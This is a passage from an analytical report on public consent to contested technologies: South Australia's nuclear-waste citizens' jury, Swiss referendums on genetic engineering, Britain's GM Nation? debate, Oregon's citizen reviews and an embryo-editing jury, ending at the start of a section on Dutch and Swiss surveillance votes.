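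However, the reviewers recommended further study, while most jurors wanted the state to stop pursuing the plan. Doubts about the forecast are a better reason to delay the plan than to reject it permanently, so the jury's answer rests more on consent and distrust of the government than on the economics.

### Complaints from both sides

Opponents of the plan suspected from the start that Weatherill wanted the jury to approve it. Invitations came jointly from the premier and the foundation, and one recipient, writing in Eureka Street, feared that the government was co-opting democratic ideas "for nefarious ends". InDaily's *Nuclear jury about the big picture, not manufacturing consent* (2016) reports that DemocracyCo, the company that ran the agenda jury, replied that its purpose was to establish whether consent existed. The verdict later gave that reply some support. But Carson partly agrees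 with the critics, because the government's publicity was one-sided and made a predetermined outcome seem plausible. The opening presentations also spent too much time on how the Commission had worked and too little on what the state would build.

The publicity may well have backfired. Jurors arrived feeling that the government was pushing something on them, and some showed the leaflets to the facilitators as proof. Their distrust was partly a response to how the government had handled this debate, and more even-handed material might have reduced it.

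Some jurors also complained to InDaily (*Nuclear jurors question witness selection process*, 2016) that the organisers had wrongly intervened in the choice of witnesses. A rumour spread that the foundation's founder had energy interests that gave him a reason to want a Yes. Carson answers that the founder's family firm had invested in solar power and had left that business in 2014, so any bias would have favoured a No.

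Supporters of the plan thought activists had captured the jury. Nigel McBride of Business SA, the state's chamber of commerce, said that "fringe groups" had won, and accused the government of squeezing years of debate into "a few weekends" (InDaily, *Nuclear fight isn’t over, vows Business SA*, 2017). Some jurors did form a bloc, putting red dots on their name tags to signal No, and the foundation noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated.

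The bloc is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Carson estimated that about 5% of jurors, some 16 people, arrived with strong views, and the majority numbered about 220. In a government survey of 4,000 South Australians, 43% supported pursuing a waste facility and 37% opposed it. Even if the remaining 20% had all turned against it, opposition would have reached only 57%, ten points short of the jury's majority. So either some supporters changed their minds during the six days, or opponents were likelier to accept the invitation. A deliberative poll could have shown which explanation was right.

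The foundation believes that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, though jurors' answers about their background were hard to verify. The jury still gave great weight to Aboriginal objections, and Weatherill called this one of the best outcomes of the process.

Carson agrees with McBride that the process was rushed. The government did not want to look slow during a jobs crisis, so it allowed six months for the whole consultation, when a project of this size needed about two years. Meeting on both days of each weekend left jurors little time to read and reflect between sessions. The fifth day ran late, which left less time for writing and made the report worse. Carson would now split such a group into seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for several days, with different witnesses, before bringing them together.

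### The referendum that never came

Weatherill first responded that the debate was not over, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). The Liberal opposition had at first welcomed the Commission's report, but its leader, Steven Marshall, withdrew support in the week after the verdict, ending the bipartisan support that was the Commission's other political condition.

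On 15 November Weatherill told parliament that the government would not change its policy or the law for now, which left a state ban on such facilities in place. He noted that the jury had rejected the plan while the survey narrowly favoured it, and argued that only a referendum could show whether the public consented. He said the decision should stay with the community because the jurors had so little trust in the government. Even if the Liberals supported the plan again and voters approved it, he said, the Aboriginal community at any proposed site would have a final veto.

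This protected Aboriginal communities better than a statewide vote could, because they would have been a small minority of voters. But it answered only part of the jury's objection, because a Yes vote would have established consent and still left the same government to build and run the site, using a forecast that its own parliament's reviewers considered incomplete.

The Liberals did not renew their support, and the referendum never took place. In October 2017 the parliamentary committee recommended that the government spend no more public money on the repository. The Liberals won the state election five months later.

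## Switzerland's votes on genetic engineering, 1992 to the present

South Australia's jurors turned down a plan whose benefits they doubted. In Switzerland's 1998 vote on genetic engineering, by contrast, many people who feared the technology voted against restricting it because they hoped it would bring new medicines. The 2005 ballot concerned only farming, and voters passed a ban on genetically modified (GM) crops.

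| Date | Question | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 1992 | Constitutional article on reproductive medicine and gene technology | Passed: 73.8% Yes | 39% |
| 7 June 1998 | Ban GM animals, the release of GM organisms, and patents on GM animals and plants | Failed: 33.3% Yes | 41% |
| 27 Nov 2005 | Keep farming free of GM plants and animals for five years | Passed: 55.7% Yes | 42% |

Every canton voted No in 1998 and Yes in 2005. About four in ten eligible voters took part each time, so turnout explains little of the change.

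### Three bans

The 1992 article was a counter-proposal to an initiative, since withdrawn, that the consumer magazine Beobachter had started. It banned changes to the genes of human germ cells, research on embryos and trade in them, and let the federal government regulate other gene technology. Hardmeier and Scheiwiller (1998), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998*, the official post-vote survey, report that the Swiss Working Group on Gene Technology (SAG) found the article much too general about animals and plants. In April 1992, a month before the vote on the article, 23 environmental, animal-welfare, farming and development groups therefore launched the "gene protection" initiative.

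The initiative would have banned making, acquiring or passing on GM animals. It would also have banned releasing GM organisms into the environment, including in field trials and as commercial crops, and patenting GM animals and plants or the methods used to make them. It made no exception for medical research, which relies heavily on GM mice.

The upper house of parliament rejected the initiative by 37 votes to 0. Parliament instead backed the "Gen-Lex" motion, which called for permits, liability rules, labelling and an ethics commission. Voters who wanted tighter control of the technology could therefore vote No and still expect new rules.

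### The researchers' campaign

The centre-right parties and the drug industry were united against the initiative, while the left was split. The Social Democratic executive recommended a Yes, although both of the party's ministers opposed the initiative (Menzi 2010, *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative*). The farmers' union settled on a No only after long arguments between conventional and organic farmers.

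Researchers, who seldom campaign in Swiss referendums, joined the No side. Times Higher Education's *Swiss vote swings against ban on genetic research* (1998) reports that they feared a Yes would force biomedical research abroad. According to the Turkish science magazine Bilim ve Teknik (1999), 428 scientists signed a full-page letter in the newspapers, but their early appeals to logic were poorly received. The No campaign's advertisements then focused on patients with kidney disease, cancer or immune disorders successfully treated with genetically engineered drugs. The campaign also renamed the proposal the "gene ban initiative". It was the most expensive referendum campaign Switzerland had seen, and it led to a formal complaint against several professors who took part.

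Swiss voters became much more favourable to gene technology between 1992 and 1998. Just after the 1992 vote, 57% of eligible voters agreed that gene technology makes new methods possible for fighting AIDS, cancer and other diseases, and 21% disagreed. In June 1998, 77% of voters agreed with the same statement and 8% disagreed. In 1997, 26% of people said that recent media coverage had turned them against gene technology, and 12% said it had turned them in favour. After the 1998 vote, the figures were 10% and 16%. Most people said the media had not influenced them at all, but people are poor judges of that. Hardmeier and Scheiwiller think that, given the situation in 1997, even a narrow No would need explaining, and that the size of the No surprised many observers.

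The rise in agreement could reflect learning, since doctors did get new engineered drugs in those six years. But while the initiative would have stopped Swiss laboratories from making GM mice to study diseases, drugs like those in the advertisements mostly come from modified bacteria or cell cultures in closed tanks, which it would have regulated but not banned. The advertisements could therefore have been accurate about the patients and still misled voters about the initiative.

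### What voters knew and what moved them

The gene initiative was better known than the other measures put to voters that day. After the vote, 65% of eligible voters could name its subject, compared with 43% for a budget measure and 35% for an initiative against political policing.

They knew less about the details. When interviewers asked what the initiative contained, 56% of those who answered described it as some sort of ban and only 7% mentioned protection, so most had adopted the opponents' label. Just 3% mentioned the ban on releasing GM organisms, which was the part that affected crops, and 2% mentioned the ban on patents. Another 11% mentioned animals, and 11% thought the initiative would ban genetic research as such. These figures understate what people knew, because people don't list everything they know when they answer an open question.

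Of the 123 Yes voters who explained their vote, 57% wanted to protect nature or stop genetic manipulation, 38% mentioned risks and 15% mentioned ethics. Of the 326 No voters who gave reasons, 30% defended research, 28% objected to bans, 23% mentioned medical uses and 22% mentioned the economy. Only 4% mentioned farming or food.

Fear of the technology was common on both sides. Among eligible voters, 58% agreed that the risks of releasing GM organisms were unforeseeable and uncontrollable, yet 44% of those who agreed and voted chose No. Presumably they thought the benefit outweighed the danger, which fits their attitudes to different uses of gene technology.

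| Opinion of people who voted in June 1998 | In favour | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene technology in medicine | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gene technology in animals | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Gene technology in general | 56% | 32% | 12% |

Of the people who opposed gene technology in animals, 48% voted against an initiative that would have banned GM animals. These No voters made up about 27% of all voters, and if they had voted Yes, the initiative would have received roughly 60% of the vote. It is hard to call their votes a mistake, because the ballot combined three bans, and someone who disliked GM animals but wanted new cancer drugs could not express both views.

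An argument about jobs also worked, alongside the medical one. Two thirds of eligible voters agreed that more chemical-industry jobs would go abroad without genetic research in Switzerland. Support for the initiative was 49% in households with incomes below 3,000 francs a month and 22% in those with incomes above 9,000. Among people who put environmental protection ahead of prosperity, only 51% voted Yes.

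### Why a temporary ban on crops passed

Gen-Lex led to the Gene Technology Act, in force since 2004. Parliament had refused to include a moratorium on GM crops, so environmental, consumer and farming groups collected signatures for an initiative to impose one. The government (Bundesrat) recommended rejecting it. According to its message to parliament, *Botschaft über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2004), the initiative required farming without genetic engineering for five years and banned the import and sale of GM plants, seed and animals for farming. Research and medicine were unaffected. Importers could still sell GM food from abroad if they had a permit, so the ban did little for people who were afraid of eating it.

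One explanation for the Yes is that people accept gene technology in medicine but not in food. In the 1998 survey, 77% of eligible voters agreed with the medical argument, but 55% also agreed that gene technology had no place in organic farming, and 60% of women and 46% of men said they would not eat GM food. The initiative's backers removed everything medical from the text, and with it the argument that had defeated them in 1998. On 28 November 2004, a year before the vote to ban GM crops, two thirds of voters approved a law that allowed research on stem cells from surplus embryos, so the Swiss had not turned against biotechnology in general.

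Voters also had little to gain from the crops, and so little reason to accept any risk from them. Nobody grew them commercially in Switzerland, and the varieties on the world market mainly helped large farms to control weeds and insects. The farmers' union, which had recommended a No in 1998, recommended a Yes in 2005 because many farmers hoped to sell their produce as GM-free. This explanation is hard to separate from the difference between medicine and food, because people like medicine partly for its obvious benefit. Voters might have judged a crop differently if it had clearly improved their health.

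The time limit on the 2005 moratorium probably made a Yes vote look cautious rather than hostile, but the evidence for this is weaker. The initiative defeated in 1998 would have banned GM crops permanently, but it would also have banned GM animals and patents, so its defeat does not show how voters would have judged a permanent ban on crops alone. The Swiss votes on nuclear power suggest that a time limit helps but isn't enough. Voters accepted a ten-year halt to new reactors in 1990 but rejected an exit from nuclear power, and in 2003 they refused to extend the halt. The 1990 halt and the 2005 moratorium were also alike in that neither stopped anything people were already doing.

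### What the research programme found

Within weeks of the vote, the government commissioned a national research programme, NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. It had 12 million francs and about 30 projects, and published its conclusions in August 2012.

In their own trials and a review of more than a thousand studies from other countries, the researchers found no health or environmental risks that came from genetic engineering itself. They attributed problems with GM crops abroad, such as herbicide-resistant weeds, to farming practices like growing the same crop year after year. The 58% who had called the risks uncontrollable in 1998 therefore differed sharply from the experts. Comparing public opinion with expert findings is fairer here than for nuclear power, because farmers in other countries had been growing GM crops on a large scale since 1996.

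The economic findings were less favourable to the crops. The varieties then available would have brought Swiss farms little or no profit, though future ones, such as plants with several resistances, might do better. Farmers could grow GM and other crops side by side at modest cost if they coordinated. Wheat modified to resist mildew did well in the greenhouse, but outdoors some lines yielded up to 56% less than unmodified controls.

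A voter could accept everything in the NRP 59 report and still vote to keep the moratorium, because if a crop brings them almost no benefit, even a very small risk is enough to justify rejecting it. But that voter could no longer cite danger to nature, the reason most Yes voters gave in 1998. The report's findings are also a poor argument for a general ban, because they concern only the varieties on the market at the time, and farmers will not buy seed that loses them money even if it is legal.

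### A five-year ban in its third decade

The voters' moratorium should have ended in November 2010. Parliament has extended it five times since.

| Decision | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | Wait for the results of NRP 59 |
| 2012 | End of 2017 | Little demand for GM crops, no agreed rules for growing them |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | Parliament rejected rules for growing GM and other crops side by side |
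| 2021 | End of 2025 | Work out how to treat gene editing |
| 2025 | End of 2030 | Finish a separate law on new breeding methods |

Parliament approved the first extension to wait for evidence. A few months after the evidence arrived, parliament extended the ban again for other reasons. A moratorium adopted because the risks are uncertain should end, or become a permanent ban, once research has reduced the uncertainty. The Swiss moratorium did neither, and it seems to have become a way to avoid a decision that would annoy either farmers and consumers or researchers.

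Each extension changed an ordinary law, so 50,000 signatures would have forced a referendum. Nobody collected them, so the extensions do not show that parliament ignored the public. The business federation economiesuisse blames the government for the most recent delay, because parliament had told it to propose rules for the new methods and it had not done so in time.

### Gene editing and an initiative without a vote

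Older genetic engineering usually inserts a gene from another organism. Newer tools such as CRISPR can also make small changes at a chosen place in a plant's own genes. Such changes can arise naturally or after radiation, which breeders have used for more than 75 years, and no laboratory test of the finished plant can show how a change came about. Switzerland's moratorium still covers plants edited with the newer tools.

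In June 2026 the European Union adopted a law that treats plants as conventional if their changes could have arisen without genetic engineering, and keeps stricter rules for those with more complex changes. Schuller writes in *Gentech* that Swiss reactions were familiar, with industry groups praising the EU's decision and both supporters and opponents of gene editing calling for action in Switzerland. In September 2024 the Swiss government had said it would write a separate law for new genetic engineering methods, and it planned to send a bill to parliament in early 2026.

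Bruno Studer, a professor of plant breeding who wants Switzerland to follow the EU, writes in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that public debate since the 1990s has shifted from health and the environment towards patents, market power and consumer choice. That is only partly true of the technology's opponents. In its magazine, SAG (2026) objects to a field trial partly because the inserted gene is patented, but also because using a different plant variety and insertion site could have unintended effects.

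The opponents had hoped to put strict rules for gene editing into the constitution through a popular initiative, "For GM-free food". Its signature sheet, the SP's *Für gentechnikfreie Lebensmittel* (2025), promised freedom of choice and protection from risks, and called the effects of GM organisms still uncertain, thirteen years after NRP 59 had reported. The initiative needed 100,000 signatures by 3 March 2026 and fell short. Its backers handed in 98,200, of which officials accepted 96,200 after a recount, according to La Télé's *Initiative pour la protection des aliments échoue* (2026).

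Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026) reports that the initiative's backers say at least 5,000 signatures went missing during the recount and have announced a criminal complaint against persons unknown. They also said they would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. Even if the appeal fails, opponents of gene editing can still force a vote on the new breeding law once parliament passes it, with half as many signatures as an initiative requires.

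## Britain, Oregon and the embryo-editing juries: deliberation on genetic engineering

Swiss voters decided in 2005 to keep GM crops out of their fields for five years. Two years earlier, the British government had put much the same question to a public debate instead of a vote. The debate, called "GM Nation?", was open to anyone, but the organisers also ran closed discussion groups, and researchers commissioned a representative survey as soon as it ended. All three used many of the same questions, so comparing them shows how much the results depend on who answers.

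### An open debate and ten closed groups

The British government lost much of the public's trust on food safety in the 1990s through its handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 1998 it began large field trials to find out how GM crops that tolerate weedkiller affect farmland wildlife, and campaigners attacked some of the sites. In 2001 an official advisory commission called for a wide public debate before anyone grew such crops commercially. The government agreed, and also ordered a review of the science and a study of the costs and benefits.

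*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how the debate worked. It began in November 2002 with nine workshops, eight of them for people not already involved in the issue. The organisers wanted lay people to define the questions, and they based the later feedback form on these discussions. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 1,000 people came to six national meetings. Councils and other large organisations held about 40 more, and local groups held over 600, by the contractors' estimate. In total, about 20,000 people took part in the meetings. Anyone could also fill in the feedback form on paper or online, and more than 36,000 people did.

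People who choose to attend a meeting about GM crops are not typical of the public, so the organisers also set up ten "narrow but deep" groups with 77 members in all. They recruited a broad cross-section of the population and, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members kept diaries and read the official booklet and anything else they could find. They filled in the same form as the public at the start of each meeting.

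### Three different pictures of public opinion

Responses on the forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM. The official report, which the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch reprints in part in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), found that 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Only 2% would accept them in any circumstances, and 8% were happy to eat GM food. The BBC mixed up the last two figures and reported that 2% would be happy to eat it.

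The 54% was less reliable than it looked, because respondents answered in their own words and analysts sorted a random sample of 2,045 answers into categories. The analysts also found that 49% wanted some condition met before anyone grew the crops. The 54%, 49% and 2% add up to more than 100%, so the analysts must have counted some people both as opposed in all circumstances and as open to GM crops on conditions.

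The survey found much milder views. The polling firm MORI interviewed 1,363 people in their homes between July and September 2003. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that only 36% opposed GM food and 13% supported it, while 39% did neither. The researchers took their attitude questions from the feedback form, so some answers can be compared directly.

| Share who agreed | Feedback forms | Representative survey |
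|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about the long-term health effects of GM food | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (on the forms, through cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment (on the forms, through less pesticide and fertiliser) | 14% | 44% |

Survey respondents and participants in the open debate almost agreed about the risks of GM food but differed widely on its benefits. Many survey respondents thought GM food might be harmful in the long run but could also help poor countries, and 56% said they had mixed feelings. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) concludes that British opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition. The open debate mostly attracted people who had already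 made up their minds.

Even within the survey, the wording affected the answers. When asked whether GM food was acceptable to them, 27% of respondents said yes, twice as many as said they supported it. Another 40% called it unacceptable, about the same share as had opposed it. People can accept a food without supporting it, so a government that asked only about support would underestimate how many people would tolerate it.

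The survey also helps to compare GM food with the hazards that Slovic and his colleagues had studied. Three quarters of respondents agreed that GM food had unknown consequences, but only 31% said that the idea filled them with dread, and 40% disagreed. In Slovic's studies, nuclear power had scored high on both unknown risk and dread.

The biotechnology industry's umbrella body claimed that statistical analysis "clearly identified" nearly 80% of the hostile forms as orchestrated by campaign groups, as the journalist Michael McCarthy reported, and the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. The figure probably came from the official report, which had used the same statistical method to sort respondents into an "implacably opposed" group (47%) and a "somewhat opposed" group (32%), 79% in total. But the method only groups people who gave similar answers, and people can give similar answers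 without being organised.

The official check for organised campaigning was also fairly weak. Analysts read 200 of the written comments and found three people who had copied the same list of questions. That rules out a mass of identical letters, but campaigners could have urged thousands of supporters to fill in the form in their own words. There are signs of uneven mobilisation, as 22% of the forms came from the South West of England, which has 8% of the British population.

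### Did learning harden opinion?

The debate's steering board reported that people's attitudes hardened the more they engaged with GM issues. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) presented this as refuting the idea that "knowledge overcomes fear". The board had two kinds of evidence, and the first, from the forms, is weak. The most hostile respondents were the most involved in the debate, while the 12% with no fixed position were the least involved. But people who are already worried have more reason to go to a meeting, so this pattern would appear even if the meetings had changed nobody's mind. Nearly three quarters of respondents said their views had stayed the same.

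The narrow-but-deep groups are better evidence, because the organisers questioned the same people twice. At the start, their members were less certain than participants in the open debate and more willing to see benefits. After two weeks, they were more worried about the risks but also more convinced of the medical benefits. According to the official account, they felt "an almost total uncertainty" about the long-term effect on health. They still wanted to delay GM crops rather than ban them permanently.

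So the groups' members raised their estimates of both the harm and some of the benefits in the voter's sum described at the start of this report. But the benefits that impressed them were medical, and those are not a reason to plant GM maize. Medical use was also the only subject on the forms without a majority against GM: 23% agreed that some non-food GM crops could have useful medical benefits, 41% disagreed and 35% were unsure. Swiss voters had made the same distinction between medicine and farming.

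The results from these groups are not enough to establish whether learning caused the change. The groups had only 77 members, and nobody tracked similar people who did not take part. The form measured attitudes, not knowledge, so it is unclear how much anyone learned. Members also chose much of their own reading in a summer when GM crops were in the news. In a letter to Nature, Campbell and Townsend criticised the organisers for using these groups as a "control" to show that the general public shared the views expressed in the open debate. According to the Open University, the organisers then played down that claim.

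Over the same months, opposition among the wider public fell, according to Ipsos.

| View of GM food | Dec 1996 | June 1998 | Feb 2003 | June 2003 | July–Sept 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 31% | 22% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Neither | 16% | 15% | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Oppose | 50% | 58% | 56% | 46% | 36% |

The debate reached well under 1% of the population, so it can hardly have caused the 20-point drop in opposition between February and late summer. Part of the drop may come from the questionnaire, because the question followed several others about GM food in the last survey and may not have done so in the earlier polls. Support did not rise. Instead, people moved from opposition to having no view either way. A few dozen people who studied the issue became more worried, while the country as a whole became less opposed.

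South Korean supporters of nuclear power later argued the reverse, that their country's deliberative poll had shown people becoming more supportive as they learned more. Neither case shows that learning always moves opinion in the same direction.

### The evaluation and the government's decision

Rowe, Horlick-Jones and Pidgeon were among the academics who officially evaluated the debate. Its budget of about £500,000 did not cover an evaluation, so the organisers did not pay them. They observed meetings, interviewed those in charge, gave participants questionnaires and commissioned the MORI survey. They judged the debate against the organisers' aims, the participants' own criteria and standards from the academic literature, such as representativeness, independence and influence on policy.

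Participants enjoyed the national meetings and mostly thought the organisers ran them fairly and competently. But the participants were not representative of the public, they had too little time, and the debate had little influence on policy. The organisers had also been slow to write down the debate's purpose. Pidgeon said in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) that the survey confirmed the widespread concern about risks and the wish for independent regulation, but that outright opposition was "probably lower" than the debate had suggested. A committee of MPs called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and blamed a lack of money, according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003).

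Before the debate, the government had promised to consider lay views alongside expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced its decision to parliament on 9 March 2004. Hansard (2004), the official record, shows that she relied mainly on the field trials. The government would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested because of their effect on farmland wildlife. It would accept one GM maize until October 2006, provided that farmers grew it only as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and that its owner studied changes in weedkiller use on ordinary maize.

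The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored 90% of the public. He was treating the forms as a poll, but they were a poor measure of public opinion, since the survey had found 36% opposed. Beckett replied that the advisory commission had never meant the debate as "some kind of referendum". That was true, but it didn't explain what the debate could have changed. A leaked cabinet minute had noted that the public was "unlikely to be receptive" to the decision, so ministers knew what people thought and went ahead for other reasons. Whittingdale's objection to the science was stronger. The trials had compared the GM maize with ordinary maize sprayed with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union was phasing out, which made the GM crop look better. Beckett answered that a new analysis in Nature had dealt with this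 problem.

Three weeks later Bayer, the maize's owner, gave up on growing it in the UK. It said that the conditions would cause open-ended delay and make a five-year-old variety uneconomic, according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004). Most people who had filled in the forms therefore got what they wanted, though not because the government had followed their advice. The law has since loosened for some crops. Since November 2025 companies have been able to apply to market gene-edited plants in England, but only if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes.

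### Oregon: twenty people write for every voter

GM Nation? collected opinions for a minister who was free to ignore them, whereas in the American state of Oregon a panel of citizens addresses voters directly. Oregonians vote on laws that citizens or interest groups propose, and since 2010 some of these votes have had a Citizens' Initiative Review, which Knobloch and Gastil (2021) describe in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*. A panel of 20 to 24 people, chosen to reflect the electorate, including its party divisions, studies one proposal for four or five days and questions campaigners from both sides and independent experts. The panel then writes a short statement with the most important facts, called key findings, and the best arguments for and against. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet that goes to every voter.

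In 2014 a panel of 20 reviewed Oregon's Measure 92, which would have required labels on GM food, and split 11 to 9 against it. Opponents, led by seed and food companies, spent more than $20 million, and supporters spent about $8 million. Polls put support at around three quarters in the summer and about half by October. After a recount, the measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

The margin was so small that the panel's statement, the advertising or any other minor influence could have decided the result. Every voter received the same pamphlet, so the vote can't show which one did. The steep fall in support also doesn't show that voters had changed their estimate of the health risk. Opponents argued that labels would raise prices and mislead shoppers, and someone could accept that argument while still being nervous about GM food.

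Two other American votes in 2014 show how much the result depended on the place and the proposal. About two thirds of voters in Jackson County, in southern Oregon, banned GM crops from the county's farms, while about two thirds of voters in Colorado rejected labels on GM food. Organisers ran unofficial trial reviews for both votes but had no reliable way of getting the statements to voters.

Survey experiments are a better guide to the statements' effects. Gastil and other researchers showed a review's statement to some Oregon voters but not others, then asked both groups factual questions about the measure. Those who read it knew more, including facts that were awkward for their own side. This is good evidence that a page written by ordinary citizens can correct mistaken beliefs. It is weaker evidence about actual elections, where many voters never open the pamphlet.

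Knobloch and Gastil pooled surveys of 318 panel members from fifteen reviews between 2010 and 2018, including all three on GM crops or food. Nearly everyone felt well informed by the end, with an average score of 4.65 out of 5 when asked whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision. Members who thought the panel had weighed the arguments carefully and treated its members with respect were more satisfied and more confident in what they had learned, but they were no more likely to have changed their minds.

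Members of the five-day panels reported more learning than members of the four-day ones (4.83 against 4.57) and a larger change of opinion (1.42 against 1.12 points on a five-point scale). But all the five-day panels met in Oregon between 2010 and 2012, so the effect of the extra day is hard to separate from that of the place or period. The organisers had shortened the reviews to save money.

These are also self-reports of feeling informed, and a quiz would have been a better test of what panellists knew. In most years the researchers asked panellists about their original opinion only after the review, because the organisers did not want them to commit themselves in advance. Panellists then tended to remember having been undecided, which made the change look smaller. Members of the 2014 panels did state an opinion beforehand, and they showed significantly more change than the others.

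### Was the food safe?

The debate in both countries was partly about whether GM food harms the people who eat it. The British government's science review had found no verifiable ill effects after seven years of extensive consumption by people and animals, though it also reported gaps in scientific knowledge. So the 85% of Britons who said in 2003 that too little was known about long-term effects were not contradicting the experts, since a slow disease might not show up within seven years.

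Much more research was available by 2016, when the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed some 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. Because Europe had rejected the technology, the Academies could compare long-term health trends in the United States and Canada, where people had been eating GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little of it. They found no difference that GM food could explain. They acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect, and they called the spread of weeds that survive weedkiller a major problem for farmers.

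Later evidence therefore weighs against the fear people expressed most often in 2003. A national comparison could miss a small effect, but it would probably have picked up a large one. People who still call the health effects unknown in the same sense have much less reason to do so than the British respondents had.

Public opposition to GM food was not necessarily a mistake. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, note that many people attribute it to misperceived risks. But in the MORI survey 34% of respondents saw no benefit from GM food for themselves, so they had as little reason as Swiss voters to accept any risk. The British cost-benefit study also found only small and limited gains for British farmers from the crops then available. The National Academies concluded that protecting public health did not justify compulsory labels,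 but that the choice also involved social and economic values beyond a technical assessment. Some Oregonians may simply have wanted to know how farmers had grown their food.

### Embryo editing: a jury of people with a stake

The British groups of 2003 left out people with a prior stake in GM crops, but in 2022 the organisers of a citizens' jury on editing human embryos chose only people with personal experience of genetic conditions. British law lets scientists edit embryos for research but forbids using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. An edit might prevent an inherited disease, but it might also cause unintended changes to the genes, and it would pass to the resulting person's descendants.

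A team led by the genetic counsellor Anna Middleton brought 21 jurors together near Cambridge for four days. The jurors considered whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen said yes and four said no. Because the question asked only whether the government should consider a change, a juror could vote yes and still think the technique far too dangerous to use now.

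Choosing these jurors had clear advantages. They knew what it is like to live with the diseases, so they could judge the benefit of preventing one better than a random sample could. The law would also affect their families most. People with this experience don't all think alike, as the four No votes show. Some disabled people object to the idea that their condition is something to remove from the population.

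But the verdict is not a substitute for public consent. People who hope for a treatment may accept more risk than others would, and may be more willing to overlook burdens on others, such as the pressure on future parents to edit their embryos. Living with a disease also doesn't teach anyone how often editing goes wrong. The jurors depended on the scientists who briefed them for that, as any other jury would have.

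A jury chosen at random would have the opposite weakness. Serious inherited diseases are rare, so a group of 21 would probably include few people who had lived with one, and the rest would have to imagine it. The organisers of a 2021 Australian jury on human genome editing recruited from the general public but asked a broader question, so we can't tell from the two verdicts how much the choice of jurors mattered. A fair test would put the same question and the same witnesses to two juries, one made up of patients and one chosen at random. If both said yes, the government would know that the people with most to gain were not alone in wanting the change. If only the patients said yes, the government itself would have to decide how much extra weight their experience deserves.

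## The Netherlands and Switzerland vote on surveillance laws

Voters gave up little by rejecting GM crops, but rejecting a surveillance law may lose them some protection against terrorism or espionage. If they accept the law, they run some risk that the state will misuse their data. Both risks are hard to judge because intelligence agencies keep their methods and results secret. The Dutch voted on an intelligence law in 2018. Since 2016 the Swiss have voted on an intelligence law, a police law and two versions of an electronic identity.

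| Date | Question | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2016 | Switzerland: Intelligence Service Act | Passed: 65.5% Yes | 43% |
| March 2018 | Netherlands: Intelligence and Security Services Act (advisory vote) | Rejected: 49.4% No, 46.5% Yes, 4.0% blank | 52% |
| March 2021 | Switzerland: electronic identity issued by private companies | Failed: 35.6% Yes | 51% |
| June 2021 | Switzerland: police measures against terrorism | Passed: 56.6% Yes | 60% |
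| Sept 2025 | Switzerland: electronic identity issued by the state | Passed: 50.4% Yes | 50% |

### What the Dutch law allowed

Under a 2002 law, the Dutch general and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, could intercept wireless traffic in bulk but could tap a cable only to follow a particular person or organisation. Most international communication has since moved to cables. *Referendum over de Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 2017* (2018), the Referendumcommissie's official information for voters, explains what the 2017 act would change.

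The services could now intercept cable traffic in bulk for an approved investigation. The official example was searching all internet traffic between the Syrian city of Raqqa and the Netherlands for unknown jihadists. The services had to destroy irrelevant data at once, but could keep unexamined data for three years instead of one and, with a minister's permission, give it to foreign agencies. The act also let them hack a target's computer through someone else's.

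The act also increased oversight. A new commission of three people, at least two of them former judges, had to approve the minister's permission before the services could use their most intrusive powers. The existing review committee, the CTIVD, would keep checking the services during and after an operation, and could now give binding rulings on complaints. Voters had to accept or reject the new powers and safeguards together, just as the Swiss had faced three bans in one text in 1998.

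### A petition, a council election and a turnout rule

Five students in Amsterdam started a petition for a referendum. According to *Resisting Securitization* (Harkema, 2020), a master's thesis on the opponents' arguments, the petition drew massive attention only after Arjen Lubach, the host of a satirical television show, asked his viewers to sign. The students needed 300,000 signatures in six weeks and handed in 417,354. The Electoral Council estimated from a random sample that 384,126 were valid.

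The Electoral Council counted 3,317,496 votes against the act and 3,122,628 for it in the referendum of 21 March 2018. Another 270,288 people cast blank ballots, so neither side had an absolute majority. The result was advisory, and the government had to reconsider the act only if at least 30% of the electorate voted.

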